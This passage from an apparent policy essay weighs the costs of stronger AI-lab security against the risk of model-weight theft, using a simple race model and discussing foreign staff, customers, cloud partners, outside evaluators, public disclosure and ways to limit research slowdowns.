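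Six weeks is 11.5 percent of a year, but that overstates the loss because smaller-scale research continued and some of the time went to alignment. The delay is probably real, though its exact length is uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and so can't check the delay. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

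### When slower research still leaves a longer lead

A simple race model shows when security is worth the lost time. Suppose a developer leads a foreign rival by L months, and a theft would erase the lead. If p is the chance of theft over the next year and s is the share of a year's progress lost to security, the expected lead is

(1 − p) × (L − 12s)

A developer with a six-month lead, no extra security and a 40 percent risk of theft has an expected lead of 3.6 months. If extra security slows the year's progress by 10 percent, the developer loses 1.2 months, and its lead without theft falls to 4.8 months. But if the security also cuts the theft risk to 10 percent, the expected lead rises from 3.6 to 4.3 months.

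| Progress lost to security | Lead if no theft happens | Expected lead with a 10% theft risk | Original theft risk at which security breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4 months | 4.9 months | 19% |
| 10% | 4.8 months | 4.3 months | 28% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.2 months | 46% |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2.2 months | 64% |

If security costs the developer 10 percent of a year's progress, it lengthens the expected lead only if the risk of theft would otherwise be above 28 percent. If that risk is 40 percent, the developer can lose up to about 17 percent of a year's progress before security shortens the expected lead. With a 30 percent loss of progress, the expected lead falls to 2.2 months.

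With the same risks and a 10 percent slowdown, stronger security benefits a developer only if its lead exceeds 3.6 months. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Security could therefore help an American developer against Chinese rivals but hurt it against domestic ones. If the developer is three months ahead of a domestic rival that would never steal from it, a 10 percent slowdown cuts that lead to 1.8 months.

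Averages can also mislead. Suppose a developer needs a four-month lead to test a dangerous model properly before a rival builds one. Without extra security, it has a 60 percent chance of getting that lead. Security that slows its work by 10 percent raises the chance to 90 percent, but security that slows it by 30 percent reduces the chance to zero.

The model leaves out several things that favor security. It doesn't count harm from criminals, who could misuse a stolen model without joining the race, or time that a developer would otherwise lose to sabotage. It also treats every slowdown as a loss. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities are advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, so some delay may be useful in itself, at least if rivals slow down too.

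Other omissions weaken the case for security. A thief may lack the chips to use everything it steals, and a rival may catch up through leaked ideas or distillation even if the weights are safe. In both cases, protecting the weights saves less of the lead than the model assumes. A permanent 10 percent slowdown would also set the developer back another 1.2 months every year, using up a six-month lead in five years even without theft.

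### Foreign-born staff

Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Several Trump administration officials see Chinese employees at these companies as a security weakness. The concern has a real basis, because a government can threaten employees' relatives who live under its control, and an American company can't easily check what someone did in another country.

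Excluding Chinese researchers would slow down the company that did it and leave them free to work for its rivals. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, claimed on a podcast that Anthropic doesn't like hiring Chinese people. Anthropic didn't immediately respond, and VietTimes mentions reports that it hired graduates of a mainland Chinese university this year. But Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly over statements by Anthropic that he considered anti-China. A researcher who leaves for such a reason takes years of knowledge to a competitor, so suspicion meant to prevent leaks can also cause them.

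Citizenship is also a weak test of loyalty. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence, was an American with a security clearance.

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue for vetting people according to risk, which would let American companies keep recruiting the best researchers. Thiergart also wants companies to welcome anyone who can pass a new kind of check. This seems better for most jobs, because limiting access by role reduces the danger from any spy, whatever their nationality. It may not be enough for the few people who handle the weights at SL5, where a company has to detect state-trained agents.

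Some precautions barely slow work or restrict access. OpenAI tells its staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit and to wipe whiteboards after meetings.

### Customers and cloud partners

Each customer could be an attacker using a false name, and each cloud partner brings technicians whom the developer didn't hire. A developer can reduce both risks by serving fewer people from fewer places. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, mainly because people could misuse it. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

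Lost revenue is the main argument against going much further. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion for each month it served no customers, nearly as much as it spent on research, training and internal use in the first half of the year. Customers also include hospitals, banks and software companies that could use a strong model to fix flaws before criminals find them. A sudden cutoff also harms people who have done nothing wrong, as happened when the US licensing order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

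Leaving a cloud partner is difficult while chips are scarce. If a developer spread its service evenly over three clouds and kept its best model off the least secure one, it would lose a third of its capacity for that model.

This balance could change as AI takes over more research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's economic value to come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from sales. If so, a developer could afford to keep its most capable model internal and offer customers only an older one. A developer that still needs sales to pay for its chips won't have that option.

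### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators need enough access to find what the company missed, and that makes them insiders. Their systems can also be a weak point, as Anthropic discovered when a testing partner's environment had an open internet connection. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter practices. To prevent the same failure, partners should now use isolated environments, check before every evaluation that the isolation works, and monitor the model throughout, although these checks slow testing.

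In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies are keeping the full promise. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes complete access expensive and annoying to provide.

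A few outside evaluators add little to the risk of espionage. If 100 employees already have access and each has a 1 percent chance of being a spy, adding ten evaluators with the same odds raises the chance of at least one spy from 63 to 67 percent. The company can also have evaluators work on its machines, where they can run tests and read internal records but can't copy the weights. There is a much stronger case for controlling how they work than for keeping them out. Without them, outsiders would have to trust what the developer says about its models and security.

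### What the public can know

A company that publishes a list of its weak controls shows attackers where to start, and it can't take back a training method once it has published it. Although Arnold has written about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, he wants to treat the most dangerous models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He argues that transparency can't stop spies.

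The objection to secrecy is that it leaves decisions about a very powerful technology to a few executives and officials. Suppose a company lets only 100 people use its best model. If its leaders used the model to manipulate an election or spy on their critics, few people could notice, and strict monitoring would make it harder for any of them to warn the public. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by researchers who count concentrated AI power in companies and countries among the dangers of rapid development. The researchers want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, but neither country could verify much if both hid all their work.

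Government oversight doesn't fully remove this concern. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the weak point in Amodei's proposed laws, arguing that nobody explains who would control the officials who could stop a model. He also fears that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

Voluntary reports also have a limit. Amodei admitted that in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Amodei has since proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside audits and publicly report serious incidents, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

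Much of what the public needs to know wouldn't help a thief. A developer can disclose that a model can find flaws in browsers, how many people can use it without safeguards, and whether anyone has tried to steal it, without revealing how it trained the model or which controls are weak. These disclosures still help rivals somewhat by showing them what is possible. That seems acceptable, because otherwise governments and voters would learn about a dangerous ability only after someone had used it.

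### Ways to reduce the cost

The most effective way to limit the slowdown is to protect fewer things. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard reserves its strictest rules for models that a developer designates as "covered" because they pass certain capability thresholds, and for related research and data. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated and require clearances only for high-risk ones. Anthropic has begun requiring restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

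Suppose strict rules slow the affected work by 30 percent, but only a fifth of a developer's research involves a covered model. If the rest continues as before, total progress slows by 6 percent. In the race model, the expected lead is then 4.8 months instead of 2.2. Limiting the rules to covered models will help less if most research comes to depend on the newest model, and setting the threshold too high would leave a model worth stealing under weaker protection.

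Restricted interfaces like those at SL3 can replace some bans. A researcher who can't export gigabytes of internal records may need only a small table of results. Researchers may not have to move to the data center either, because Thiergart and colleagues allow secure offices in places such as San Francisco to connect to the isolated network. Each interface still has to be built and reviewed, so interfaces work best for tasks that many researchers repeat. Unusual experiments would still need special approval.

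The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare strict measures early but switch them on only when a model needs them would also save time. If full SL5 security slowed research by 30 percent, two years of it would delay progress by 7.2 months. Preparation that slowed research by 3 percent would delay it by less than one month over the same period. Dean forecasts that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even with a top-priority government effort, so the Task Force's six-month target depends on doing the slow work in advance.

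Preparation also has to include the researchers. The Apollo researcher warns that if a security team simply announced a new SL5 system, the system would fail under the volume of exception requests from staff who couldn't do their jobs. A developer could find many of these problems early by having one research team work under the strict rules for a month. The trial would also measure how much the rules slow the team down, which is the number most needed for the race model.

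Governments could help developers make up some of the lost time. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a certain security level. Common rules would also help, because if every American developer accepted the same 10 percent slowdown, their relative positions would hardly change. Each would still lose 1.2 months a year against a Chinese rival that didn't slow down, so the rules would have to prevent enough theft to offset that loss.
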